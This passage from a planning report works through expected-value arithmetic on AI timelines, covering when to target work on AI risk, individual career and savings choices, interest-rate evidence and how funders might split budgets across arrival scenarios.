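|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power having good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people thinking well and striking good bargains with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
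| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

(The note gives 0.14 and 0.043 for 2045, but the probabilities multiply to 0.16 and 0.042.)

Taylor's first row shows how she reasoned. For 2027, she gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, and a 22% chance of a coup if it did. She gave China a 10% chance of such a lead, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it gained one. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. By 2035, she thought the American coup risk would fall to 10% but China's chance of a decisive lead would rise to 30%, so the chance of avoiding both improves only to about 80%.

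By Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 29% more if AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027 (0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29). By MacAskill's, it is worth 54% more (0.068 ÷ 0.044 = 1.54). Taylor thinks an excellent future is about four or five times as likely as MacAskill does, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the two dates, because each ratio uses only one person's estimates.

The break-even rule follows directly. Call the risk reduction a person could achieve R and the value of the future V. Work aimed at 2027 does more good, if that scenario turns out to be the real one, when

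R(2027) × V(2027) > R(2035) × V(2035),

which means that R(2027) must be more than 1.29 or 1.54 times R(2035). Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 one.

That rule leaves out probability. A planner who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 has to double the thresholds of 1.29 and 1.54, to about 2.6 and 3.1. A planner who cares only about avoiding takeover, and considers all futures without a takeover equally good, can replace either original threshold with 1.

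Forethought's advice differs according to who is asking. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly pass the threshold, so it suggests they focus on early arrival. It suggests funders aim nearer to 2035, when they could use more money well. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, the formula changes to

value of the work = improvement in the future × chance of avoiding takeover.

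Taylor and MacAskill think that chance is higher on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and AI will probably improve more slowly at the critical time. If the chance were 60% for 2027 and 80% for 2045 (invented figures), the same improvement would be worth a third more in 2045. They tentatively advise this group to focus on dates around 2045.

The advice for experienced staff goes out of date quickly. When the note came out, the end of 2027 was almost two years away. By November 2026, little more than a year was left, so fewer projects could finish in time.

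Taylor calls most of her numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt especially unsure about the last row. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the most valuable date. The arithmetic supports their caution, since the advantage of 2035 shrinks from 29% and 54% to about 19% and 30% if the last row is the same for every date. They name extreme concentration of power as the main reason a 2027 arrival is worse, yet the row for it accounts for a difference of only 5% or 8%. More of the gap comes from the row on values, partly because that row also reflects their worry about power ending up with, say, 100 people. The formulas are much more useful than the numbers, and planners can use them with their own estimates.

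### Whether most people should still focus on early arrival

In reply to Ord's case for broad timelines, Greenblatt accepted the wide range of dates but thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He gave fully automated AI research about a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also argued that early scenarios have more leverage, because they are more neglected, more dangerous and easier to plan for, and because people think better about problems that feel close. He expected work aimed at early arrival to stay more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early.

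Work on a scenario can make the most difference when the outcome is still in doubt. A more dangerous scenario leaves more risk to reduce, but some scenarios may be dangerous precisely because nothing anyone does in the time available would help.

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (Multiplier) shows how much a decision could change because of leverage. Levin asks when the decisions that matter most for AI will be made, which may be years before or after AI reaches a given level of ability. He reports that Greenblatt put roughly 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that.

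Suppose someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make her 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036. Without the degree, she gets 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance. With it, she misses the first 15 points but gets 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is slightly better. Levin then assumes that work before 2029 is three times as valuable as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third as valuable. The shares of importance become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The degree now scores 60, while going straight to work scores 87.

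In this simple version, the degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. Levin says his multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong", since he adapted them from a 2024 survey inside the grant-maker Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question. But without a multiplier of this kind, Greenblatt's figures would favour later work, because 85% of the importance comes after 2028.

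In the interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed with Greenblatt that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected advice that everyone should work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. Work on early scenarios has extra leverage because few people are preparing for them, and that advantage shrinks as more people follow the advice. If everyone followed it, nobody would be building the treaties and institutions that take a decade. Ord would rather people specialise so that the community covers the range of possible dates.

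He can also point out that projects differ more than scenarios do. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives TAI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Suppose it would do twice as much good as a quick project that is useful whenever TAI arrives. The book scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The quick project scores 0.8 plus 0.2 times its extra leverage in the early scenario, so that leverage would have to exceed 4 for the quick project to be the better choice. Someone whose best slow project is only slightly better than her best quick one should choose the quick one.

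Greenblatt's claim that work focused on early AI does little harm if AI comes late is weaker for companies and safety advocates than for researchers. Ord worries about AI companies giving up their principles to please whoever is in power now, and about safety advocates doing the same to please whichever company is ahead. If AI takes until the late 2030s, both may have given up their principles to influence people who no longer have power.

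Ord's argument doesn't establish that the next person to join the field should prepare for a late arrival, because that depends on what everyone else is doing, and nobody has a good count. Ord worries that the field has begun to bet on early dates, but he only suspects this, and Levin isn't sure that the field's current split is far from what his weights imply. Greenblatt's main doubt about his own view is that perhaps a large share of the work should go into improving the future in ways beyond avoiding takeover, where later scenarios may have more leverage. He didn't believe this but was very uncertain. Forethought recommends something close to it.

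Some people can plan without settling the dispute over timelines. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a strong intervention shouldn't depend on every small change in the forecasts. For example, campaigning for a pause might be worthwhile whether AI is three or fifteen years away. The essay admits that other policies depend more on timing, and a student choosing a degree can't avoid the question.

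### Leverage in the four scenarios

For the worked example, suppose leverage is 1.5 in scenarios 1 and 2 (where TAI arrives by the end of 2030), 1 in scenario 3 and 0.5 in scenario 4. These invented figures suit someone who can start work now and expects plenty of help later. The reverse order (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1.5) suits someone whose work takes many years to produce results.

In the illustrative set, scenario 1 has a raw weight of 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30 under the early-leaning figures. The four raw weights total 1.15, so scenario 1's share is 0.30 ÷ 1.15, or 26%. The table shows the results for each order with each set of probabilities.

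| Scenario | Illustrative probability | Weight if early work has more leverage | Weight if late work has more leverage | Faster probability | Weight if early work has more leverage | Weight if late work has more leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: TAI and strong AGI by the end of 2030 | 20% | 26% | 9% | 50% | 55% | 29% |
| 2: only TAI by the end of 2030 | 30% | 39% | 26% | 30% | 33% | 35% |
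| 3: TAI in 2031–2040 | 30% | 26% | 39% | 15% | 11% | 26% |
| 4: neither before 2041 | 20% | 9% | 26% | 5% | 2% | 9% |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

In the illustrative set, scenario 3 is 1.5 times as likely as scenario 1. If scenario 1 has 1.5 times the leverage of scenario 3, each gets 26% of the weight. If the order of leverage is reversed, scenario 3 gets more than four times the weight of scenario 1. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore have good reasons to prepare for different decades if they disagree about leverage.

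Leverage matters about as much here as the choice between the two sets of probabilities. Someone who believes the faster set but does slow-growing work gives scenario 1 a weight of 29%, while someone who believes the illustrative set but can act immediately gives it 26%. They disagree about when strong AGI will arrive, but they give nearly the same weight to its arriving by 2030.

Scenario 2 is the only one that gets at least a quarter of the weight in all four cases. A planner who can't settle either dispute should therefore make sure to prepare for it.

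Neither order suits every planner. A funder who accepts Forethought's reasoning would give scenario 3 the most leverage and the scenarios on either side less. The weights aren't budget shares, because each extra dollar spent on a scenario usually achieves less than the one before it. They also go out of date. If thousands of people started preparing for arrival by 2030, the leverage of 1.5 would be too high for the next person to join them.

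## How individuals can plan careers and savings

A funder can divide a budget among the four scenarios, but a person usually has only one job at a time, and which job she should choose depends on what she wants. Someone who wants to influence how AI turns out should consider her leverage in each scenario, meaning how much her work could change the result. Someone who mainly wants to keep earning a living should consider how each scenario would affect her income. Many people want both, but the two aims can conflict. For example, a one-year contract at an AI safety charity may be a good way to influence AI but an unreliable way to pay a mortgage. It therefore helps to plan for the two aims separately.

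### Comparing a job with a doctorate

Both kinds of planner can compare their options in the same way:

1. List the options, including mixed ones such as working for two years and then studying.
2. Estimate how long each would take to pay off.
3. Give each option a value in each scenario.
4. Multiply the values by the probabilities and add them up.
5. Find the probability at which the best option changes.
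6. If two options come out close, prefer the one that keeps others open.

Suppose a graduate who wants to influence AI can take a policy job now or start a doctorate that lasts about five years. If strong AGI arrives by the end of 2030 (scenario 1), she will still be a student, so the doctorate is worth nothing. If it arrives later, she will have time to use her training. The values in the table are invented and already include leverage, so she should multiply them by plain probabilities. The weights from the previous section would count leverage twice.

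| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Expected value, illustrative set | Expected value, faster set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job now | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Doctorate now | 0 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Job for two years, then doctorate | 2.5 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

The doctorate is clearly better on the illustrative probabilities, and the job is better on the faster ones. To find where the choice between them flips, call the probability of scenario 1 *p* and let the other three keep their illustrative proportions. If scenario 1 doesn't happen, the job is worth 6 and the doctorate 10.25 on average. The two are equal when

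5*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 10.25(1 − *p*),

which gives a *p* of about 46%. The graduate doesn't need a precise forecast, only a view on whether scenario 1 is more or less likely than that.

The threshold also depends on the relative probabilities of the other scenarios. If these match the faster set, in which late arrival is much less likely, the choice flips at 34%. Someone who believes the faster set is therefore further from changing her mind than comparing 50% with 46% would suggest.

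She should test the values too, since she has probably thought less about them than about the dates. A doctoral student can publish useful work before she graduates. If that made the doctorate worth 2 in scenario 1, the first threshold would rise from 46% to 59%. But if she has overestimated the later benefits, and the doctorate is worth 8 and 9 in scenarios 3 and 4, its lead on the illustrative set almost disappears (6.0 to 5.8).

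The mixed option is never the best in the table, but it comes within 0.3 of the best on both sets, so it is a reasonable hedge for someone who can't decide which set to believe. If, during her two years at work, she recognised scenario 1 in time to stay in the job, the option would be worth 5 there, and its expected values would rise to 8.4 and about 6.5, the highest on both sets. She shouldn't count on that, because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are almost upon us. A university that lets her defer her place, or leave early with a master's degree, gives her some of this flexibility with little downside.

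### How personal fit can outweigh the forecast

The table assumes that she would be equally good at both. If she would be 1.3 times as good at research as the table assumes, the doctorate is the better choice even on the faster set. If she would be 1.5 times as good at the job, the job is the better choice even on the illustrative set. Differences of that size between a person's options are common. A talented organiser who hates working alone could easily be twice as useful in the job as in research, and she would also be less likely to quit the job than the doctorate.

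Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. Some options take five to ten years to pay off, such as founding a research field, training students, advancing in government or completing a doctorate. In Forethought, he guesses that if one of these is someone's best option before she allows for AI timelines, it will still be her best about half the time afterward.

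His own example is the book from the previous section. It takes about five years to have much effect and, on his forecast, keeps about 80% of its value. He had hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. After it came out, he thought there wasn't time for another. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

The 80% figure is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. Someone who believes the faster set of forecasts sees an even chance of strong AGI by the end of 2030, so she should expect the book to keep at most half its value. To be worth writing, it would have to be at least twice as good as a quick project, even before she counts the extra leverage of early work. Ord's examples, a book and a charity, also both succeeded. Giving What We Can, which he launched with Will MacAskill in 2009, has persuaded more than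 10,000 people to join, but most new charities and books achieve far less, and a fair estimate has to include them.

### Todd's advice by career stage

In an interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded in May, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours discussed career planning using three scenarios for when AI will outperform people at most tasks. They range from AGI by 2029 to progress stalling for decades. Unlike the four scenarios in this report, his don't separate the arrival of powerful but limited AI from that of strong AGI.

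Todd doesn't think everyone needs to bet on the earliest date. A new graduate and a senior government official differ enormously in what they can do this year, so each should weigh the urgency of the risks against their career stage. In the worked example, the graduate's job is worth 5 in scenario 1. An official choosing between her post and the same doctorate should stay in her post, even on the illustrative set, if her work in that scenario would be worth more than 17, a little over three times the graduate's figure. An official already drafting AI rules could well exceed that.

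Mid-career people may not need long retraining. Todd says it is quite possible to move into operations, communications or policy work on AI within a few months. He suggests a short course of reading, asking people at prospective employers what they need, applying widely and producing one piece of work to show employers. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers effective, many said their biggest shortage was of people who could manage, hire and keep the accounts. Todd also says METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate the projects would take about four to seven and a half years, so some could still be unfinished at the end of 2030.

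Todd was promoting a new book on careers, and his charity exists to steer people into this kind of work, so he has reasons to make the move sound easy. Even if good applicants are scarce, most applicants may still be rejected. A planner who can't afford months without pay could test his claim by applying before she resigns.

### A plan from 2023

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, published the assumptions he was using to plan his own life. He planned as if he had four years, until about 2027, before AI progress meant he should substantially change what he was doing. He assumed it would then take three more years, until about 2030, for AI to transform the world beyond recognition. His median estimate for the first phase was longer than four years.

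He compared himself to a student in the first year of a four-year degree. Each month is about 2% of the degree, which is too much to waste but leaves room to learn. He planned to spend about 70% of his effort on work that would pay off within the four years, about 20% on learning things with no immediate use, and a little on preparing for what came next. He had felt exhausted and rushed for much of the previous year and guessed this had made him less productive.

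The first date has held up well, but a plan built on his median would have been late by either of two tests for when the second phase starts. He expected that phase to start when AI companies saw themselves as building models that would very soon be transformative. Anthropic was saying something close to that by March 2025, when it told the White House to expect "powerful AI" by early 2027, so by this test the phase began about two years early. If the phase starts only when AI can take over most AI research, the November 2026 forecast from Lifland and his colleagues would put it in 2027, on schedule.

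This is only one person's plan, but it illustrates a sensible way to use a planning date. He chose a date earlier than his median, which makes sense for anyone who would lose more by preparing too late than too early, and he still kept a fifth of his time for slow investments. The second date, 2030, is still unresolved.

### Which work is exposed

Someone who wants to protect her income can use the same table, replacing influence with earnings and leaving out leverage. She should give extra weight to bad outcomes, because losing half her income would hurt her more than a 50% raise would help.

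For her, it matters a great deal whether AI does part of a job or all of it. Todd gives the example of radiologists, who are more numerous than before and earn around $500,000 a year in the United States, despite long-standing predictions that AI would replace them because it is good at reading images. They spend only about a third of their time on images, and the rest talking to patients, working with other staff and deciding whether to trust a scan. By the bottleneck formula, even instant image reading would make them only 1.5 times as productive, and Todd himself estimates a gain of 20–30%.

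Whether a gain like that creates or destroys jobs depends on demand. If each worker gets 25% more done, employers need only 80% of their staff when customers buy the same amount as before, but 120% when lower prices lead customers to buy 50% more. Todd therefore favours work that society could use much more of, such as healthcare or software, over work with fixed demand, such as preparing annual tax returns.

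Partial automation can also be followed by changes that are worse for workers. Cash machines halved the number of staff a bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open. Banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only when smartphones let customers bank without a branch. A teller hired early in that period had a good career, but one hired at the end did not.

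AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Other factors, such as weak hiring in technology firms, may have contributed. But the result fits the evidence on messy work, since employers often give beginners the clearly specified, easily checked tasks that AI does best.

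The likely pattern differs between the two arrivals:

| Kind of work | If AI is powerful but limited | If strong AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly specified and easy to check, such as routine programming or standard reports | Most exposed, especially for beginners | Exposed |
| Messy judgement, such as managing people or handling a crisis | Pay may rise, because AI's output needs direction and checking | Exposed, because such AI could by definition do it |
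| Complex physical work, such as plumbing | Little exposed | Depends on how fast robots improve and get cheaper |
| Work people value because a person does it, such as some caregiving and art | Little exposed | Could grow, if customers still have money to spend |

Moving into management therefore protects well against limited AI but poorly against strong AGI. It is also hard for the people who need it most, those starting their careers, because they usually learn judgement by doing junior work for a few years, and that work is disappearing. Someone who already has a job can move towards its messier parts, but someone without one may have to accept lower pay at first to get a post with real responsibility.

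Todd advises most students who could get well-paid office jobs against retraining as plumbers, because the pay gap is still large. Suppose the office job pays $80,000 and falls by 3% a year, while plumbing pays $55,000 and rises by 3%. The wages would be equal after about six years, and the plumber would take about 13 years to catch up in total earnings. The gap would close much sooner in scenario 1, but few people could finish an apprenticeship and earn much from it before robots began to improve too. For someone who was already undecided between college and a trade, Todd thinks AI strengthens the case for the trade.

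Economists don't know what strong AGI would do to wages overall. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, a 2026 paper, cites models by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI. In Epoch AI's model, as Todd describes it, wages rise tenfold even after full AGI, then crash years later once firms have fully deployed the technology. If 1% of tasks always needed people, wages could keep rising indefinitely, because those tasks would be the bottleneck for everything else. But a displaced accountant would benefit only if she could do one of the remaining tasks.

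### Why the two arrivals pull savings in different directions

Limited AI gives people fairly ordinary reasons to save. Some will earn more, while others will lose their jobs, and savings will give them time to look for work or retrain. Strong AGI makes the decision much harder. If wages collapsed, a household might live off its assets. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) points out that households could lose labour income yet gain through their claims on capital. But extra savings would hardly matter if AI made everyone rich, and would be worthless if it killed everyone.

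A simple calculation helps to separate this question from the one about timing. Suppose a saved dollar is three times as useful as normal to someone who has lost her wages, and useless if she is dead or has everything she wants. Let *p* be the probability of strong AGI and *q* the share of strong-AGI outcomes in which she loses her wages and still needs money. The average usefulness of the dollar is

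(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 3*q*.

This is above the normal value of 1 whenever *q* is more than a third, whatever *p* is. So on these assumptions, two people who agree about *q* but disagree about timelines should adjust their saving in the same direction, though by different amounts, and a belief that AGI is near doesn't by itself justify spending everything.

### What interest rates suggest

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned the reasons for saving less into a test of whether financial markets expect TAI soon. If people expect to be much richer in a few years, they have less reason to save now. The same is true if they expect to be dead. Either way, fewer people want to lend, so interest rates rise. In the simplest version,

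r = ρ + σg,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how strongly people prefer the present (including their chance of dying), g is growth, and σ is how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In the model, the 30-year rate would rise by 13 percentage points if investors saw a 50% chance of TAI by 2027, and by 6.5 points if they saw a 50% chance by 2032. The American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By the end of March 2026 it had reached 2.75%, its highest in 20 to 25 years, as Halperin noted in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He attributed most of the recent rise to inflation and monetary policy, and thought markets still did not expect a transformation soon.

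The interest-rate test can detect only an extreme kind of transformation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) defines TAI as AI that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Halperin says it would be hard to detect even 5% growth from interest rates. AI that revolutionised warfare or a few sciences but left most of the economy much as before might not affect rates noticeably at all.

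Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, when a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea behind the test, although a diagnosis is far more reliable than a forecast about AI.

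Later work has questioned whether interest rates would rise, because households differ in what they own. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI would redirect wages to whoever controlled AI systems, in proportion to their wealth when AI arrived. In this model, people race to acquire assets before then, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. In Maresca's second model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero because workers who can't invest in risky assets fear for their wages and put everything they can into safe ones. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*, but a range from almost zero to 16% is of little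 help in planning for retirement.

Markets have moved the opposite way from the original prediction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) covers 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier. The pattern survived several statistical tests, so random timing is unlikely to explain it, but the cause is unclear. On the simplest theory, investors had come to expect slower growth in consumption, or had decided that an extreme outcome was less likely. Another possibility, from Maresca's second model, is that investors expected faster growth but ordinary savers expected to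 miss out on it.

Another explanation concerns government finances rather than households. Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would make government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy much faster than spending does. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt. That depends on Congress not using the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

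Low interest rates are some evidence against explosive growth within a decade or two, but weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023, and households can't reliably use them to predict their own returns. Share prices are no easier to interpret, because faster growth would raise company profits but higher interest rates would make distant profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in 20 years is worth about $55 now at an interest rate of 3% and $15 at 10%, so it would have to be almost four times as large to make up the difference. Even someone who knew when strong AGI would arrive couldn't infer from the date which assets would do well.

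What money will buy afterwards also depends on politics. A government might tax the owners of AI heavily and send everyone a share. Halperin hopes that a fast-growing economy would have plenty to distribute, but says he has no clear picture of how the distribution would work.

### Choices that are costly to reverse

Because so much is uncertain, the worst plans are usually the ones a person can't undo. Spending a pension early is the clearest example. Suppose a 45-year-old withdraws and spends $100,000 of her pension because she expects strong AGI by 2030. If she is wrong, and the money would have grown by 4% a year after inflation, she will have about $219,000 less at 65. To make that up, she would need to save an extra $7,400 a year for 20 years, on top of any tax or penalty for early withdrawal. Even on the faster set, strong AGI has a 50% chance of not arriving by the end of 2030.

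Borrowing heavily has the same problem. Chow and colleagues point out that if you think there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow at 0%, you expect to repay only half of what you borrow. That is correct on average, but a household that survives owes the whole debt, almost certainly at a much higher rate than a government pays, and perhaps after losing a salary to AI that was powerful but limited.

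Other choices are hard to reverse for reasons that have little to do with money. A nurse who lets her licence lapse may need to retrain, and a worker who leaves a secure post at 55 may never get another. Someone in either position who wants to work on AI safety could first ask for unpaid leave or work part-time.

Leaving education is easier to reverse than spending a pension, but fewer people return than intend to. A student who thinks AI will make her degree useless should compare leaving with taking a year's leave of absence, which would let her try a job. If she has one year left, she loses little by finishing, even in scenario 1, and the degree protects her in the other three. If she has five years left and a good job offer now, the choice is much closer, and taking the job may well be better.

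## How organisations can divide money and set review points

A foundation, a government or a large company can prepare for both the early and the late arrival of advanced AI, but it has to decide how much to spend on each scenario, how much to save, and what news should change the plan.

### A rule for dividing a budget

A funder can start by giving each scenario a weight equal to its probability multiplied by its leverage. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, the funder should spend everything on the scenario with the greatest weight. In practice the best projects get the first grants, so later grants do less good. The funder can model this simply by assuming that each doubling of spending on a scenario adds the same benefit, so that benefit grows with the logarithm of spending.

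Call the weights w₁ to w₄, the amounts spent x₁ to x₄, and the whole budget B. The funder wants to make

w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + w₃ ln x₃ + w₄ ln x₄

as large as possible while spending exactly B. One more dollar on scenario 1 adds w₁ ÷ x₁, and likewise for the others. If that figure is higher for one scenario than for another, moving a dollar to it does more good. The best split therefore makes w ÷ x the same for all four, which means that spending is proportional to weight:

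spending on a scenario = B × its weight ÷ the sum of the weights.

With logarithmic returns, the percentage weights worked out earlier for the illustrative probabilities therefore become budget shares.

| Scenario | Share if early work has more leverage | Share if late work has more leverage | What the money might buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: TAI and strong AGI by the end of 2030 | 26% | 9% | Detailed plans for using safety techniques that already exist |
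| 2: only TAI by the end of 2030 | 39% | 26% | Defences against AI-assisted hacking, help for workers whose tasks AI takes over |
| 3: TAI in 2031–2040 | 26% | 39% | Recruiting students, building up AI safety research in China |
| 4: neither before 2041 | 9% | 26% | Ordinary long-term research and education |

(The examples for scenarios 1 and 3 come from Forethought.)

Choosing the wrong set of shares wastes less money than the large difference between the two sets suggests. If returns are logarithmic, using the first set when the second is right is equivalent to losing 22% of the budget. An organisation that can't settle the argument about leverage can use the average of the two sets, which is 17%, 33%, 33% and 17%, and lose the equivalent of only about 6% of its budget whichever set is right.

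The shares also depend on how quickly returns fall. Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling a year's spending on research would make the stock of research grow 23% faster. If benefits in each scenario followed that curve, returns would fall a little more slowly than in the logarithmic case, and the first set of shares would become 25%, 45%, 25% and 5%.

### When to depart from the rule

Dividing a small budget can leave some scenarios with too little money to be useful. A foundation with $500,000 would give scenario 4 about $43,000 under the first set of shares, which won't pay a researcher for a year. If the smallest useful grant is $100,000, the foundation should drop scenario 4 and divide the money among the other three in the same ratio as before, which gives them about 29%, 43% and 29%.

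Some work, such as training officials to test AI systems, is useful whenever AI arrives. Under the rule, the last dollar spent on each of the four scenarios does the same amount of good. A dollar spent on work that helps in all four therefore does more good than a specialised dollar if, in each scenario, it is more than a quarter as effective as a dollar specialised for that scenario. Much general work should pass that test, so a funder should look for it before dividing up the remaining money.

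A funder also has to consider what others are doing. Suppose other funders already spend $60 million on scenario 1, $20 million on scenario 2, $8 million on scenario 3 and $2 million on scenario 4, and a new foundation has $10 million to add. Even on the early-leaning weights, it should give scenario 1 nothing. Its best split is about $1.2 million for scenario 2, $6.1 million for scenario 3 and $2.7 million for scenario 4. (If its leverage figures already allow for how crowded each scenario is, it shouldn't make this correction a second time.)

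### Spending now or saving for later

Money that a funder doesn't spend this year can earn a return and pay for better-informed work later, unless AGI arrives first. Cook and Corlouer built their 2022 model to find the best compromise. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and splits it each year between research on safety and influence over AI developers. The money changes according to

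M′ = rM − x_R − x_I,

where M is the money left, M′ is how fast it grows or shrinks, r is the rate of return, and x_R and x_I are the yearly spending on research and influence. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, and their results fade. Cook guessed that influence loses half its value in under three years, as developers rise and fall, while research lasts much longer.

Together, research and influence determine how prepared the world is. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, so early preparation helps little, the middle stretch helps a lot, and the last stretch helps little again. The funder chooses the spending plan that maximises

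∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the money available each year.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
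|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The timing of AGI matters most when the problem is hard. If AGI is close, the funder must spend fast to reach the steep part of the curve, but if it is decades away, savings can grow until they are large enough to make a difference. The best plan beats spending a steady 4% a year by 39% with medium difficulty and a median AGI date of 2030. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the gain is less than 2%, so a funder who picks a poor rate loses almost nothing.

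The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, sometimes no more. It leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which he and Corlouer consider probably its biggest weakness, and it assumes that spending can't delay AGI. In their runs, the heaviest spending came after the most likely arrival date, and one reader wondered whether that was a reason to reject the model. Spending that late makes some sense if the money is growing faster than the yearly chance of AGI is falling, but the result relies on their assumption that the money grows fast, at 20% a year at first. In a rival model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending never exceeded 5% a year, even with early arrival, so the 35% figure is far from settled.

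More than half of the $32.3 billion counted in October 2022 as belonging to the effective altruism community was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks later. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the chance of success by 31% and can make it better to save for longer. However, timelines have since shortened, which favours spending sooner. The 2030 column looked aggressive at the time, but it matches the faster set of probabilities. About half the period covered by the column's averages has already passed, so they are not suitable as advice for 2027.

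Suppose a foundation has a $100 million endowment that earns 8.5% a year. If it spends 30% of the balance at the start of each year from 2027, by the end of 2030 it will have spent $83 million and have $33 million left. If it spends 5% a year instead, it will have spent $21 million and have $113 million left. If strong AGI arrives then, it will be too late for most of the $113 million to help.

The source of the money has changed too. Forethought expects AI safety funders to be fairly rich if AI arrives soon, because many of them have invested in the leading AI companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. On longer timelines, the funders' shares are more likely to crash or to lose value as rivals overtake today's leaders. So funders would have the most money when there is the least time to spend it. That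 is a reason to build teams now that could use a large sum quickly, but Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy shows the risk of promising grants from money that hasn't arrived.

Cook and Corlouer also tested what they call a fire alarm, which is advance warning of exactly when AGI will arrive. If funders get six months' warning and can spend 10% of their money in that time, the plan does 36% better than with no alarm. With a year's warning and 20%, it does 56% better. Real signs will be much less clear, but the result suggests that watching for them is worth a serious effort. It also suggests that a reserve is much more useful if the funder has decided in advance what to buy with it.

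### The costs of preparing too early and too late

Governments face a similar problem on a larger scale. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues begin with a common argument for preparing early. If TAI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the result could be dangerous systems without safeguards and a rush to regulate them. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will only have hired its experts and built its testing centres early.

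The argument is easy to state as a rule. If preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the chance of needing it is p, then preparing is worthwhile when

p × L > C.

The loss prevented has to be more than five times the cost at the illustrative 20% probability of strong AGI by the end of 2030, and more than twice the cost at the 50% probability in the faster set.

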